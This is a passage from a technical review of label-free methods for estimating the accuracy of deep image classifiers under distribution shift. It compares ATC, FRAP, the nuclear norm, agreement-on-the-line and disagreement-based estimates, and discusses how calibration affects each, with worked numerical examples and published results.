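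Another approach, by Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, matches each prediction on new radar echoes to a label, keeping the labels in the same proportions as in the reference set. It uses the matching with the lowest total penalty, where a prediction's penalty is higher the less probability it gives to its matched label. The penalty threshold is set so that the share of reference predictions at or above it equals the error rate on the reference set.

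Suppose half of the reference echoes contain a target and half contain only background clutter. On 100 new echoes, the detector reports clutter 80 times and a target 20 times, always with a probability of 0.95. Its average confidence suggests an accuracy of 95%. But only 50 of the 80 clutter predictions can be matched to a clutter label. The other 30 must be matched to target labels, so the method counts them as errors and estimates an error rate of 30%. If the class proportions are unchanged, the true error rate is at least 30%. If targets have become rarer, the 80 clutter predictions may all be right. Zang and colleagues explicitly assume unchanged proportions, and on measured radar data their method was more accurate than the other label-free methods they tested.

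*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), introduces FRAP, a method that uses a second network. This is either CLIP or SigLIP, a large model trained on images and captions from many sources. FRAP adjusts the second model's temperature so that its probabilities resemble those of the network under test, then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. To compute the score, it multiplies the tested network's probability for each class by the averaged probability and adds up the results. If both models give zebra 0.9 and wildebeest 0.1, the score is 0.82. If the second model reverses these figures, the score falls to 0.50. FRAP then sets a threshold on this score as ATC does.

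Over 18 groups of target sets, FRAP had an average error of 6.53 points with CLIP and 7.32 with SigLIP. COTT, an earlier method that also applies a threshold to matching costs, came close to FRAP at 6.72. The average error was 8.45 for ATC with the highest probability, 8.48 for ATC with negative entropy, and 12.30 for average confidence.

The threshold contributes much of FRAP's accuracy. Removing it raised the average error with CLIP to 10.04 points and increased the error in 15 of the 18 groups. When Li, Zhao and colleagues kept the threshold but replaced the second model's predictions with random ones, the error was 8.10, slightly below ATC's. The choice of temperature also mattered, as the error was only 5.65 with SigLIP's own fixed temperature instead of the adjusted one.

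Their results are also less favourable to ATC than those of 2022. On the newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, ATC's errors were 12.00 and 12.67 points with the two scores, against 11.54 for average confidence. On handwritten digits they were 10.27 and 13.80, against 1.97. ATC still had smaller errors on the natural ImageNet shifts, at 2.45 and 1.48 against 5.81. Training stage may partly explain the difference, because Li, Zhao and colleagues averaged over networks saved at different stages of training, while Garg and colleagues reported results for fully trained ones. However, Garg and colleagues had found similar results when they stopped training early.

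## Tests across datasets and across architectures

The 2022 tests of ATC relied mostly on one network design, DenseNet121. In 2025, Deng and colleagues compared 12 label-free measures on many more networks. Six of the measures use confidence, two use how evenly a network spreads its predictions over the classes, and four combine both. ATC is one of the confidence measures, and it sets its threshold so that the share of predictions above it equals accuracy on the reference set. None of the 12 measures uses dropout passes, so the study tests the thresholded share and provides only indirect evidence about the unanimous share that Hu and colleagues plotted.

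Deng and colleagues also rescale both axes before they fit a line. The probit transform replaces each percentage with the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. A straight line on these axes can be a curve on ordinary ones. For example, if rescaled accuracy is always 0.5 below rescaled share, shares of 50%, 84% and 97.7% correspond to accuracies of 31%, 69% and 93%. Accuracy then rises by about 1.1 points per point of share over the first interval and 1.8 over the second. A high R-squared therefore means that share and accuracy follow a smooth curve of this kind, which is a weaker finding than a straight line on the original axes.

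### One network on many datasets

For each network, Deng and colleagues plotted one point per corrupted dataset. They used all 95 datasets in ImageNet-C, all 95 in CIFAR-10-C, and 95 more that they made by corrupting CUB-200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species. They also used 30 sets from ImageNet-3D, whose corruptions account for the depth of the scene. The table gives the R-squared between ATC's share and accuracy.

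| Corrupted sets | R-squared for ATC, by network |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | VGG-11 0.939, ResNet-20 0.931, RepVGG-A0 0.836 |
| CUB-200-C | PMG 0.970, ResNet-50 0.851, ResNet-101 0.461 |
| ImageNet-C | Vision Transformer 0.977, DenseNet 0.977, CLIP-ConvNeXt 0.976, CLIP-ViT 0.958, ConvNeXt 0.409 |
| ImageNet-3D | Vision Transformer 0.991, DenseNet 0.989, CLIP-ViT 0.989, ConvNeXt 0.982, CLIP-ConvNeXt 0.973 |

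The share tracks accuracy closely in most rows, but it clearly fails to for ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C and ResNet-101 on the birds. With an R-squared of 0.977, the errors in predicting rescaled accuracy from the share are about 15% as large as the original spread in rescaled accuracy. With ConvNeXt's R-squared of 0.409, they are 77% as large, so knowing the share hardly narrows down ConvNeXt's accuracy.

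The network's design can't fully explain the failure. ConvNeXt's R-squared is 0.982 on ImageNet-3D, and CLIP-ConvNeXt, which has the same basic design but was trained on images and captions, reaches 0.976 on the sets where ConvNeXt fails. The failure is specific to a particular trained network on particular data, so a good result on one family of corruptions doesn't guarantee a good result on another, even for the same network.

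The figure for ConvNeXt also needs some caution. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023), the conference version of this research, reported an R-squared of 0.888 for ATC with ConvNeXt on the same 95 sets. Its figures for the Vision Transformer and DenseNet were close to the later ones. Neither paper explains the change for ConvNeXt. The two may have used different trained copies of it, which would limit the failure to one of those copies. The failure with ResNet-101 appears in both papers, with an R-squared of 0.351 in the conference version. Its rank correlation there was only 0.775, so the share often put the bird sets in the wrong order, and a curved relation can't fully explain the low R-squared.

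### Prediction diversity and the nuclear norm

Confidence measures treat each prediction separately, so they don't capture how predictions are spread across classes. When pictures are corrupted, a network often assigns most of them to a few classes, and it may do so confidently. Deng, Suh and colleagues counted how many pictures four networks assigned to each ImageNet class and measured how even the counts were. This evenness, which is calculated without using confidence, had a rank correlation above 0.95 with accuracy across the ImageNet-C sets.

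The nuclear norm combines the two signals. Put the output probabilities in a matrix P with one row for each of the n inputs and one column for each of the k classes. The nuclear norm ‖P‖\* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far its rows extend in separate directions. It is large when individual predictions are confident and when different inputs get different labels. Deng and colleagues divide it by its largest possible value:

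score = ‖P‖\* / √(min(n, k) × n).

For two pictures and two classes, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Discriminability and Diversity*, give an explicit formula. If the network gives zebra a probability of x for one picture and y for the other, then

‖P‖\* = √(x² + (1 − x)² + y² + (1 − y)² + 2|x − y|).

Dividing by 2 gives the score. The table applies this to four invented cases.

| Probability of zebra, picture 1 | Probability of zebra, picture 2 | Average confidence | Score |
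|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.51 |

Average confidence is the same in the first two rows, but the score is much lower when the network labels both pictures as zebras. If one picture shows a zebra and the other a wildebeest, the lower score is right because one of those labels is wrong.

Over the four groups of corrupted sets, the nuclear norm had an average R-squared of 0.984, compared with a published 0.891 for ATC (averaging ATC's group means gives 0.877). The nuclear norm did better mainly because it never failed badly in these tests. About 70% of the gap comes from ATC's two failures, ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C and ResNet-101 on the bird images, where the nuclear norm reached 0.967 and 0.987. ATC was slightly better for all five networks on ImageNet-3D.

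However, the tests favour measures of diversity. The corrupted sets keep the nearly equal class sizes of the originals, so any unevenness in the predictions must come from errors. In these tests, even a measure that only checks how evenly the predicted labels are spread across classes had an average R-squared of 0.935, higher than ATC's.

When the classes really are uneven, the nuclear norm can mislead. For two classes and fully confident predictions, the score is

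(√q + √(1 − q)) / √2,

where q is the fraction of inputs that the network labels as zebras. If 90% of the pictures show zebras and the network labels every picture correctly, the score is 0.89. If only half show zebras and the network still labels 90% of them as zebras, at most 60% of its labels can be right, but the score is again 0.89.

Deng and colleagues tested this weakness with a Vision Transformer on versions of ImageNet-C in which some classes were rarer than others. The nuclear norm remained reliable when the rarest class had at least 40% as many pictures as the most common, and became less reliable below that. Average confidence remained reliable at every level of imbalance they tried. Camera-trap datasets can easily be more uneven than that 40% threshold, since a few species may account for most of the pictures. If the class proportions are known, an estimator can use them instead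 of assuming an even spread. Zang and colleagues did this for their radar detectors by matching predictions to the training proportions. Their errors were mostly below 10 percentage points and did not clearly depend on how far the mix of predicted classes had shifted. Average confidence was more sensitive to that shift.

Another practical drawback of the nuclear norm is that a score of 0.8 does not mean an accuracy of 80%. Converting scores to accuracies requires fitting a line to labelled, shifted datasets, whereas ATC needs only the labelled reference set to estimate accuracy. Deng and colleagues fitted a line for each method to corrupted pictures, then compared six natural ImageNet collections with those lines. The natural collections lay close to the nuclear norm's line, but sketches and ObjectNet, a set of object photographs, strayed from ATC's line. The nuclear norm's higher R-squared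 is still of little direct use to someone who has no labelled shifted data.

### Many networks on one dataset

Deng and colleagues tested whether the same measures can pick the best of several networks by ranking many networks on one dataset at a time. For ImageNet, they used 180 ordinary classifiers and 90 vision-language models (networks trained on pictures with text, such as CLIP). They used 65 networks for CIFAR-10, 45 for Camelyon17 (tissue slides that may contain tumours) and 66 for iWildCam (camera-trap pictures). The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each measure and the networks' true performance, which is macro-F1 for the last two datasets and accuracy for the others.

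| Target set | Average confidence | Difference of confidence | ATC | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 0.709 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.939 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 0.828 | 0.953 | 0.950 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 0.833 | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-10-Noise (heavy noise) | 0.049 | 0.228 | 0.220 | 0.939 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.192 | 0.046 | 0.111 | 0.772 |
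| iWildCam | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.835 | 0.876 |

ATC ranks the networks almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1. On the noisy pictures and the tissue slides, its correlations are too small to distinguish from zero with so few networks. (The CIFAR-10.1 figure may be unreliable, because four of the 12 measures have exactly the same values there as on the similar CIFAR-10.2, which looks like a copying mistake.)

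Much of ATC's success on the new photographs probably comes from its use of the reference set's labels. ATC uses them to make each network's share of confident predictions equal its accuracy on that set. If the new data resemble the old, the shares change little, and the networks stay roughly in order of their reference accuracy.

The second column of the table makes it possible to separate the effect of the labels from that of confidence. The difference of confidence is

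reference accuracy − (average confidence on the reference set − average confidence on the target set).

One estimate of a network's accuracy on a target set adds a constant to its average confidence on that set. The constant is the network's accuracy minus its average confidence on a reference set, so it corrects for general overconfidence or underconfidence, but computing it requires labels for the reference set. For a single network, the constant is the same for every target set, so the estimate and average confidence rank datasets in the same order. The constant differs between networks, and adding it raises the rank correlation on ImageNet-V2 from 0.709 to 0.988 without further information about the target images.

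Reference accuracy alone would also rank networks very well on such data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), accuracy on ImageNet-V2 followed accuracy on the original test set with an R-squared of 0.997 across 50 networks. On Camelyon17, the R-squared was 0.263. ATC's ranking likewise succeeds on ImageNet-V2 and fails on Camelyon17. The relationship between reference and shifted accuracy also fails under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023), networks with reference accuracies of 92% to 95% had accuracies from 10% to 50% under shifts like these.

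In *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking Across Diverse Test Conditions?*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet pictures was a fairly weak guide to accuracy on ImageNet-R, partly because vision-language models follow different trends from ordinary classifiers. ATC still has a rank correlation of 0.950 with accuracy on ImageNet-R, so the networks' confidence on the new pictures must contribute something beyond their accuracy on the ordinary ones. Average confidence, which needs no labels, reaches 0.828.

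On iWildCam, average confidence is better than ATC. This is compatible with Jeon and colleagues' finding that confidence was an unreliable guide at individual cameras, because they followed one classifier across many sites, while here 66 networks label the same collection. Confidence can be good enough to choose a network for camera-trap pictures and still not show where that network will fail.

The nuclear norm had an average rank correlation of 0.883 across the three groups of datasets, compared with 0.760 for ATC. Its advantage was largest on the noisy pictures and the tissue slides. A network that performs badly under heavy noise tends to put most pictures into a few classes, and the nuclear norm reflects this whatever the network's usual level of confidence.

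### Differences in confidence between 523 classifiers

A larger study, of 523 ImageNet classifiers, helps explain why each network needs a separate correction. In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) measured how well calibrated each network's confidence is and how well it separates right predictions from wrong ones. They measured separation as the chance that a right prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one.

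An example of two stock-market models shows that calibration is independent of separation, which is how well confidence distinguishes right predictions from wrong ones. Model A is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but the share of its predictions above any confidence threshold can only be 0% or 100%, so that share can't be used to detect a change in accuracy. Model B is badly calibrated, but its share above 0.5 equals its accuracy exactly, and would on new data too if its confidence followed the same pattern. Good separation can therefore matter more than good calibration for a thresholded share.

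The accuracy of the confident group, a₁ in the earlier arithmetic, differs widely between real networks, even on ordinary ImageNet pictures, before any shift. One Vision Transformer was 99% accurate on the 47% of ImageNet pictures it was most confident about. EfficientNet-V2-XL didn't reach even 95% accuracy on its most confident predictions, however few of them Galil and colleagues kept. Two networks can therefore have the same share of confident predictions but differ widely in how many of those predictions are correct.

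A network's size or accuracy does not predict these differences either. Within the DLA family, larger and more accurate networks were worse calibrated but better at separating right from wrong predictions, while the reverse was true in the XCiT family. Training also matters. Distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another's outputs, improved both calibration and this ability to separate predictions more than any other training method in the study, sometimes even when the imitated network was poor at both. Linander and colleagues had already found with three small networks that the link between uncertainty and accuracy depends on the design, and the results from the 523 classifiers show how common such differences are.

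### Agreement between different networks

If ranking depends so much on reference accuracy, it would help to know when that accuracy carries over to new data. Baek and colleagues found a way to check this without labels. Instead of confidence, they used the agreement between separate networks, which is the fraction of inputs for which two networks predict the same label.

They drew two sets of points on the same probit axes, with the reference set on the horizontal axis and the target set on the vertical:

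- For each network, its accuracy on the two sets.
- For each pair of networks, their agreement on the two sets.

On many datasets, the accuracies lay close to a straight line, and so did the agreements. Surprisingly, the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. The agreements formed a line only where the accuracies did. Baek and colleagues named this pattern agreement-on-the-line.

Fitting the agreement line takes no target labels, so one can use it in place of the accuracy line. On CIFAR-10 images with added fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% reference accuracy has a probit value of 1.645. Multiplying by the slope and adding the intercept gives 1.192, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of 88.3%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

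Their more elaborate version also uses each network's agreement with the others on the target set. The table compares this version's average error, in percentage points, with ATC's.

| Target set | R-squared of the accuracy line | Error of the agreement method | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
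| Satellite images | 0.998 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 4.95 | 12.12 |

Where the line fits well, the two methods are about equally accurate on average, although ATC does worse on networks with low accuracy. They differ more on the last two datasets, where the agreement method has errors of about 5 points and ATC's errors are more than twice as large. The scattered agreements on those datasets are a sign that the agreement method's estimates are poor, but ATC provides no such sign.

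The method needs at least three networks, so someone who has only one finished network can't use it. The networks can be saved copies from different stages of a single training run, which gave average errors of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2. The match between the two lines seems to be particular to neural networks. Baek and colleagues found that for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, the agreements could form a line with a different slope or intercept.

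Theory only partly supports this pattern. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) analyses simple two-layer networks whose first layer has fixed random weights. It proves that the lines for error and disagreement can have the same slope but different intercepts, and that whether an exact line appears depends on what the two networks share, such as their training data or their random weights. A common way of keeping weights small during training makes the line only approximate.

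Kim and colleagues studied why the accuracies form a line under some shifts and not others. For linear classifiers on data that follow bell curves, the line is exact if the shift only rescales the class averages and the spread around them. The line breaks if the averages change direction or the spread changes shape, as happens when someone adds equal noise to every pixel. The researchers then adapted the networks to the unlabelled new pictures, for example by recomputing the statistics that normalise their internal signals. After adaptation, the shift inside the networks was close to a simple rescaling, and the lines returned. On Camelyon17, the R-squared for accuracy rose from 0.33 to 0.97. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, the error of the estimates fell from 11.99 to 2.34 points. These estimates apply to the adapted networks, not to the unadapted ones that someone may already be using.

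The relation between reference and target accuracy can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features can make the networks that are most accurate on the reference set the least accurate on the target set.

Foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then fine-tune briefly for a task, pose a further problem. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested several ways of making a group of networks from one such model. The two lines matched reliably only when each copy started fine-tuning with a different random final layer. Copies that differed only in the order or selection of their training examples made too many of the same mistakes on the new data. For CLIP on CIFAR-10-C, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 14.6% of the true accuracy with random final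 layers and 37.0% with reordered data.

In the reordered case, the agreements still formed a good straight line, so the label-free check would have passed. But the line was too close to the diagonal, where target accuracy equals reference accuracy, so the estimates were far too high.

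## Calibration and agreement between repeated predictions

Two predictions for the same picture may agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. Whether agreement matches accuracy depends on calibration. The mathematics is the same whether the predictions come from separate networks or from dropout passes of one network.

Suppose a random pass gives an input the label k with probability pₖ. Two passes both give k with probability pₖ², so they agree with probability Σₖ pₖ². For T passes, the probability that all agree is Σₖ pₖᵀ, which extends the earlier pᵀ calculation to every label. If the label is zebra with probability 0.9 and wildebeest with probability 0.1, two passes agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and 50 passes all agree with probability about 0.005.

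If 90 of 100 photographs with these probabilities show zebras and 10 show wildebeest, a single pass gets 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82 right on average, which matches the 82% agreement between two passes. If only 60 show zebras and the other 40 show wildebeest, a single pass gets 58 right on average, but the agreement is still 82%.

Accuracy here means the accuracy of one random pass. A network that always outputs its most frequent label would be right on 90 of the photographs in the calibrated case, which is closer to what people usually mean by accuracy.

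### The Generalization Disagreement Equality

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the rate at which separately trained networks agree with each other is often close to their average accuracy. The Generalization Disagreement Equality holds when expected agreement equals expected accuracy, or equivalently when expected disagreement equals expected error. The paper reports results for many copies of the ResNet18 network, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Copies that differed only in their random starting weights had an average accuracy of 66.3% and agreed with each other on 69.3% of test pictures. When the copies also had different training pictures, accuracy was 66.4% and agreement was 65.2%.

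Jiang and colleagues proved that the equality follows from a condition they call class-aggregated calibration. For each input x, let qₖ(x) be the fraction of predictions that choose class k, over all the random variation in the network. The condition is that, for every value q,

Σₖ P(true label is k and qₖ(x) = q) = q × Σₖ P(qₖ(x) = q).

Among all pairs of an input and a class with the value 0.9, the class must be correct in 90%, and among those with the value 0.1, in 10%. This condition covers every class, whereas ordinary calibration checks only the network's chosen label.

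If m combinations have the value q, then under the condition, q × m of them contain the correct class. A random prediction chooses that class with probability q, so these combinations contribute q² × m to the expected number of correct predictions. Two random predictions both choose a given class with probability q², so all m combinations contribute q² × m to the expected number of agreements. These contributions are equal at every value of q, so the expected number of correct predictions equals the expected number of agreements.

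If the condition fails, the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE) limits the damage. For N inputs, let m_q be the number of combinations with value q, and c_q the fraction of them in which the class is correct. Then

CACE = Σ_q (m_q / N) × |c_q − q|,

and

|expected agreement − expected accuracy| ≤ CACE.

The bound holds because each value of q adds q × (c_q − q) × m_q / N to the gap, and q is at most 1. With 60 zebras among the 100 photographs, the calibration error is 0.3 for zebra plus 0.3 for wildebeest, or 0.6, while the gap is 0.82 − 0.58 = 0.24. The bound was also loose in practice for the ResNet18 copies with different starting weights, where the gap was 0.030 and the calibration error was 0.098.

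Agreement can also match accuracy without calibration. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, one of two classes is predicted with probability 0.1 on half the inputs and 0.2 on the other half, so two predictions agree 75% of the time. If that class is correct for 25% of the inputs in the first half and none in the second, accuracy is also 75%, although neither half is calibrated. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting performance on shifted data, calibration error was much higher on a set of cell images than on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, yet agreement had a higher rank correlation with accuracy on the cell images (0.979 against 0.926).

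### Calibration and the unanimous share

The proof holds for any source of random variation, including dropout, although Jiang and colleagues tested separately trained networks. It concerns agreement between two predictions. Fifty passes can't all agree more often than two do, because pₖ⁵⁰ is never larger than pₖ². Under class-aggregated calibration, the expected share of inputs on which all fifty agree is therefore at most the accuracy of one pass, and equals it only if the passes agree on every input.

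Calibration doesn't make the relation linear either. In the three invented datasets below, with two classes and 50 passes, the predictions are perfectly calibrated.

| Dataset | Inputs | Accuracy of one pass (%) | Two-pass agreement (%) | Unanimous share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all at 0.9 and 0.1 | 82 | 82 | 0.5 |
| B | 64% certain, 36% at 0.5 and 0.5 | 82 | 82 | 64 |
| C | 60% certain, 40% at 0.5 and 0.5 | 80 | 80 | 60 |

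A and B have the same accuracy but very different unanimous shares. C is less accurate than A, yet its unanimous share is about 60 points higher. B and C lie on a line because they mix the same two kinds of input in different proportions. A linear relation between accuracy and the unanimous share therefore requires a condition beyond calibration, such as a fixed accuracy within each group.

Calibration does restrict how often unanimous predictions can be wrong. A large unanimous share is possible only if most inputs have a label with a probability very close to 1, and a calibrated network is nearly always right about those. If a share s of inputs is unanimous over T passes, the condition requires the network to be right on at least

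s^(1/(T − 1))

of them. VGG16 was unanimous on 79.7% of the CIFAR-10 pictures with 50 passes, so the minimum is about 99.5%. Its unanimous predictions were 99.57% correct on the clean pictures, which just meets the requirement, and 95.10% correct on the brightened ones, which does not. Its dropout passes were therefore overconfident on the brightened pictures, but finding this out took labels.

### Kirsch and Gal's objections

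The main objection in Kirsch and Gal (2022), *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, is that the theorem requires calibration on the data where accuracy is being estimated, and checking this requires labels. Someone with those labels could measure accuracy directly, and someone without them has to assume that calibration carries over from other data.

That assumption can fail badly, as Jiang and colleagues' own results show. They trained each network on one of four picture styles (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested it on all four, with the same seven classes throughout. These are some of the results for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

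| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | CACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 97.6 | 96.8 | 0.05 |
| Cartoons | Art | 74.5 | 74.7 | 0.11 |
| Photographs | Art | 66.9 | 73.5 | 0.29 |
| Sketches | Photographs | 48.0 | 70.9 | 0.52 |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 32.8 | 79.0 | 1.07 |

Agreement is almost equal to accuracy for networks that moved from cartoons to art. For networks that moved from photographs to cartoons, agreement is 46 points higher than accuracy. These networks agree more often than the cartoon-to-art networks but are less than half as accurate. Agreement is higher than accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations with different styles.

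Kirsch and Gal then tested whether calibration stays constant as disagreement rises. They trained 25 copies of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. They first measured calibration on the pictures where the copies disagreed least, then gradually added pictures with more disagreement. All three of their measures of calibration got worse as they added these pictures on both datasets, and calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10. They found the same pattern with five networks on ImageNet, and with 25 networks adapted to photographs and tested on art, cartoons and sketches.

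This undermines the theorem as a guarantee, because the bound becomes weaker as the networks disagree more, which is when a user most needs an accuracy estimate. But the gap between disagreement and error levelled off rather than continuing to grow in the same way, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement, apart from a constant offset. A shortage of pictures with high disagreement does not explain this, since each step on CINIC-10 added about 10,000 pictures to an initial 50,000. Kirsch and Gal concluded that the empirical regularity is real but calibration does not explain it. Their result resembles the straight lines for the unanimous share, although they compared growing subsets of one dataset rather than separate datasets.

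They also object to the word "disagreement". The quantity 1 − Σₖ pₖ² is the error rate a classifier would have if its probabilities were correct and it drew its labels at random from them. Calculating it takes only one network's output probabilities, so it doesn't measure disagreement between two networks. In their example, class A is correct 70% of the time and class B 30%, but a model always gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8. Two labels drawn at random from the model's probabilities agree 68% of the time, but each has only a 38% chance of being right.

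After reading a preprint of this critique, Jiang and colleagues added a caveat to the published version of their paper. They accept that checking calibration would require labelled test data and so "defeat the purpose" of the method, but maintain that calibration may be safe to assume when the new data come from the same source as the training data. The equality is then useful for comparing networks on such data, but it can't be relied on under distribution shift.

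### How miscalibration affects each share

A network has at least two kinds of confidence, its output probability and the agreement among its dropout passes, and either can be miscalibrated when the other is not. The table shows how three changes affect the share of predictions above a fixed probability threshold, measured with dropout off, and the share on which all dropout passes agree (the unanimous share).

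| Change | Accuracy with dropout off | Share above a fixed threshold | Unanimous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final scores double | same | may rise | same |
| The dropout rate falls | same | same | usually rises |
| Confident predictions are wrong more often, with the same outputs | falls | same | same |

Too many predictions exceed a fixed confidence threshold when a network is overconfident, and too few do when it is underconfident. Temperature scaling can correct this, but it doesn't change the share of inputs on which all dropout passes agree, because it doesn't change the label any pass predicts. If the passes agree too often, reducing that share requires changing the passes, for example by raising the dropout rate.

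The share of highly confident predictions can still track accuracy if a network is overconfident by a constant amount. ATC, for example, sets a higher threshold for an overconfident network. Overconfidence causes problems when it grows as the data get harder. If a network's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% while its average confidence falls only from 95% to 90%, labels from the easier data aren't enough to determine how much the relation between confidence and accuracy has changed. Agreement among dropout passes has the same weakness, which is why the bucket estimate in Aries was usually too high.

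Hu and colleagues address miscalibration by arguing that their tests included both an overconfident network, VGG16, and an underconfident one, ResNet101. They inferred this from the share of predictions above a threshold and did not report a calibration error. About 90% of VGG16's predictions had a probability above 0.9, but its accuracy was also about 90%, so this share alone doesn't establish overconfidence. On the brightened pictures, the published shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are consistent with an average confidence anywhere from about 86% to 98%. VGG16's accuracy on these pictures was 91.4%, so it could be overconfident, underconfident or neither.

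The evidence of miscalibration is stronger for ResNet101. On the brightened pictures, it was 63.9% accurate, but only about 10% of its predictions had a probability above 0.7. It could still be calibrated if nearly all its other predictions had probabilities slightly below 0.7, but that would be unusual.

Hu and colleagues may be right about both networks, but their claim is about output probabilities, and the unanimous share doesn't depend on the scale of the scores behind those probabilities. The straight lines for VGG16 and ResNet101 therefore provide little evidence about whether the relation holds when dropout agreement itself is miscalibrated.

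### Confident errors from small training sets

A network can become overconfident because training continues to raise its confidence even after it labels every training picture correctly. The training loss falls as the correct labels get higher probabilities, so the network can still lower it by multiplying all its scores by a larger number. This also raises its confidence on new pictures, but its accuracy on them depends on what it has learned from the training set.

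In *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020) cut 50 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 dataset to a tenth of their size, or about 50 training pictures each. On test pictures from the reduced classes, the network's average confidence was 72.8% but its accuracy was only 39.6%. On the other classes, its average confidence was 90.9% and its accuracy was 84.1%.

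They also proved that a small training set can cause such errors in a simple artificial problem. One classifier learns from n examples and another from 30n, and both become almost certain about every input. The classifier with fewer examples has at least a 90% chance of being wrong on at least 1 in 20n inputs, while the other has at least a 90% chance of never being wrong. The difference comes from rare features that the smaller set is likely to miss.

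Larger scores raise the share of predictions above a fixed threshold but not the unanimous share, whereas missing training examples can inflate both. For example, a network trained without any pictures of zebras from behind might give such a picture the same wrong label in all 50 dropout passes.

Wrong training labels tend to have the opposite effect, making a network underconfident. When Zhao and colleagues gave each label in half the classes a 30% chance of being randomly reassigned, the network was 68.9% accurate on correctly labelled test pictures from those classes, with an average confidence of 62.7%. When they did the same in all the classes, the network performed best on held-out pictures early in training. It had not yet fitted all the training labels, so its scores had not grown as large.

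Overconfidence has causes other than a small training set. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression, a much simpler method than a neural network, is inherently overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters. It also cites evidence that a network's structure affects calibration more than its size does.

### Calibration in current vision networks

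A correction such as temperature scaling, fitted on familiar data, may not work when the data change. In the newest measurements, by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy on ImageNet from 9.4 to 1.6 percentage points for ConvNeXt and from 3.8 to 2.1 for the Vision Transformer. But for EVA, another recent network, the gap was 1.8 points larger with temperature scaling than without it at the fourth of five levels of image corruption, and 3.4 points larger at the fifth. EVA was underconfident on clean images, so temperature scaling raised its confidence. Corruption then raised its confidence further relative to its accuracy.

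In August 2026, *Beyond Accuracy* reported similarly mixed results for satellite images. At the strongest level of shift, temperature scaling increased the gap by 5.8 points for the network DOFA-Base and 3.9 for Panopticon, but reduced it by 5.7 for Prithvi-v2-300. Ensembles of separately trained networks often helped more, reducing the gap by 18.2 points for OLMo-Base and 15.3 for Clay, though they increased it by 2.7 for Prithvi.

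Newer designs may keep confidence closer to accuracy as the data change. Hekler and colleagues found that shifts raised confidence relative to accuracy only slightly in the recent networks but much more in the older ones, and they recommend ConvNeXt for its reliability under shift. Yet Deng and colleagues found that ATC's share tracked ConvNeXt's accuracy poorly across the corrupted ImageNet sets. The two studies may have used different trained copies of ConvNeXt. Hekler and colleagues also averaged over 19 corruption types at each level of severity, which can hide large differences between types.

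Newer designs may not keep their advantage on other kinds of pictures. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs, every design they tested, including ConvNeXt, became less well calibrated as its errors increased. They attribute the better results on ImageNet to extensive earlier training on similar pictures rather than to the design.

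## Shifts that separate confidence from accuracy

Blurring or darkening pictures usually lowers a network's confidence along with its accuracy, though confidence may fall less. Other shifts lower accuracy but leave confidence almost unchanged or, in a few cases, raise it. The share of highly confident predictions then stays high, so accuracy estimates based on it are too high.

### New kinds within known classes

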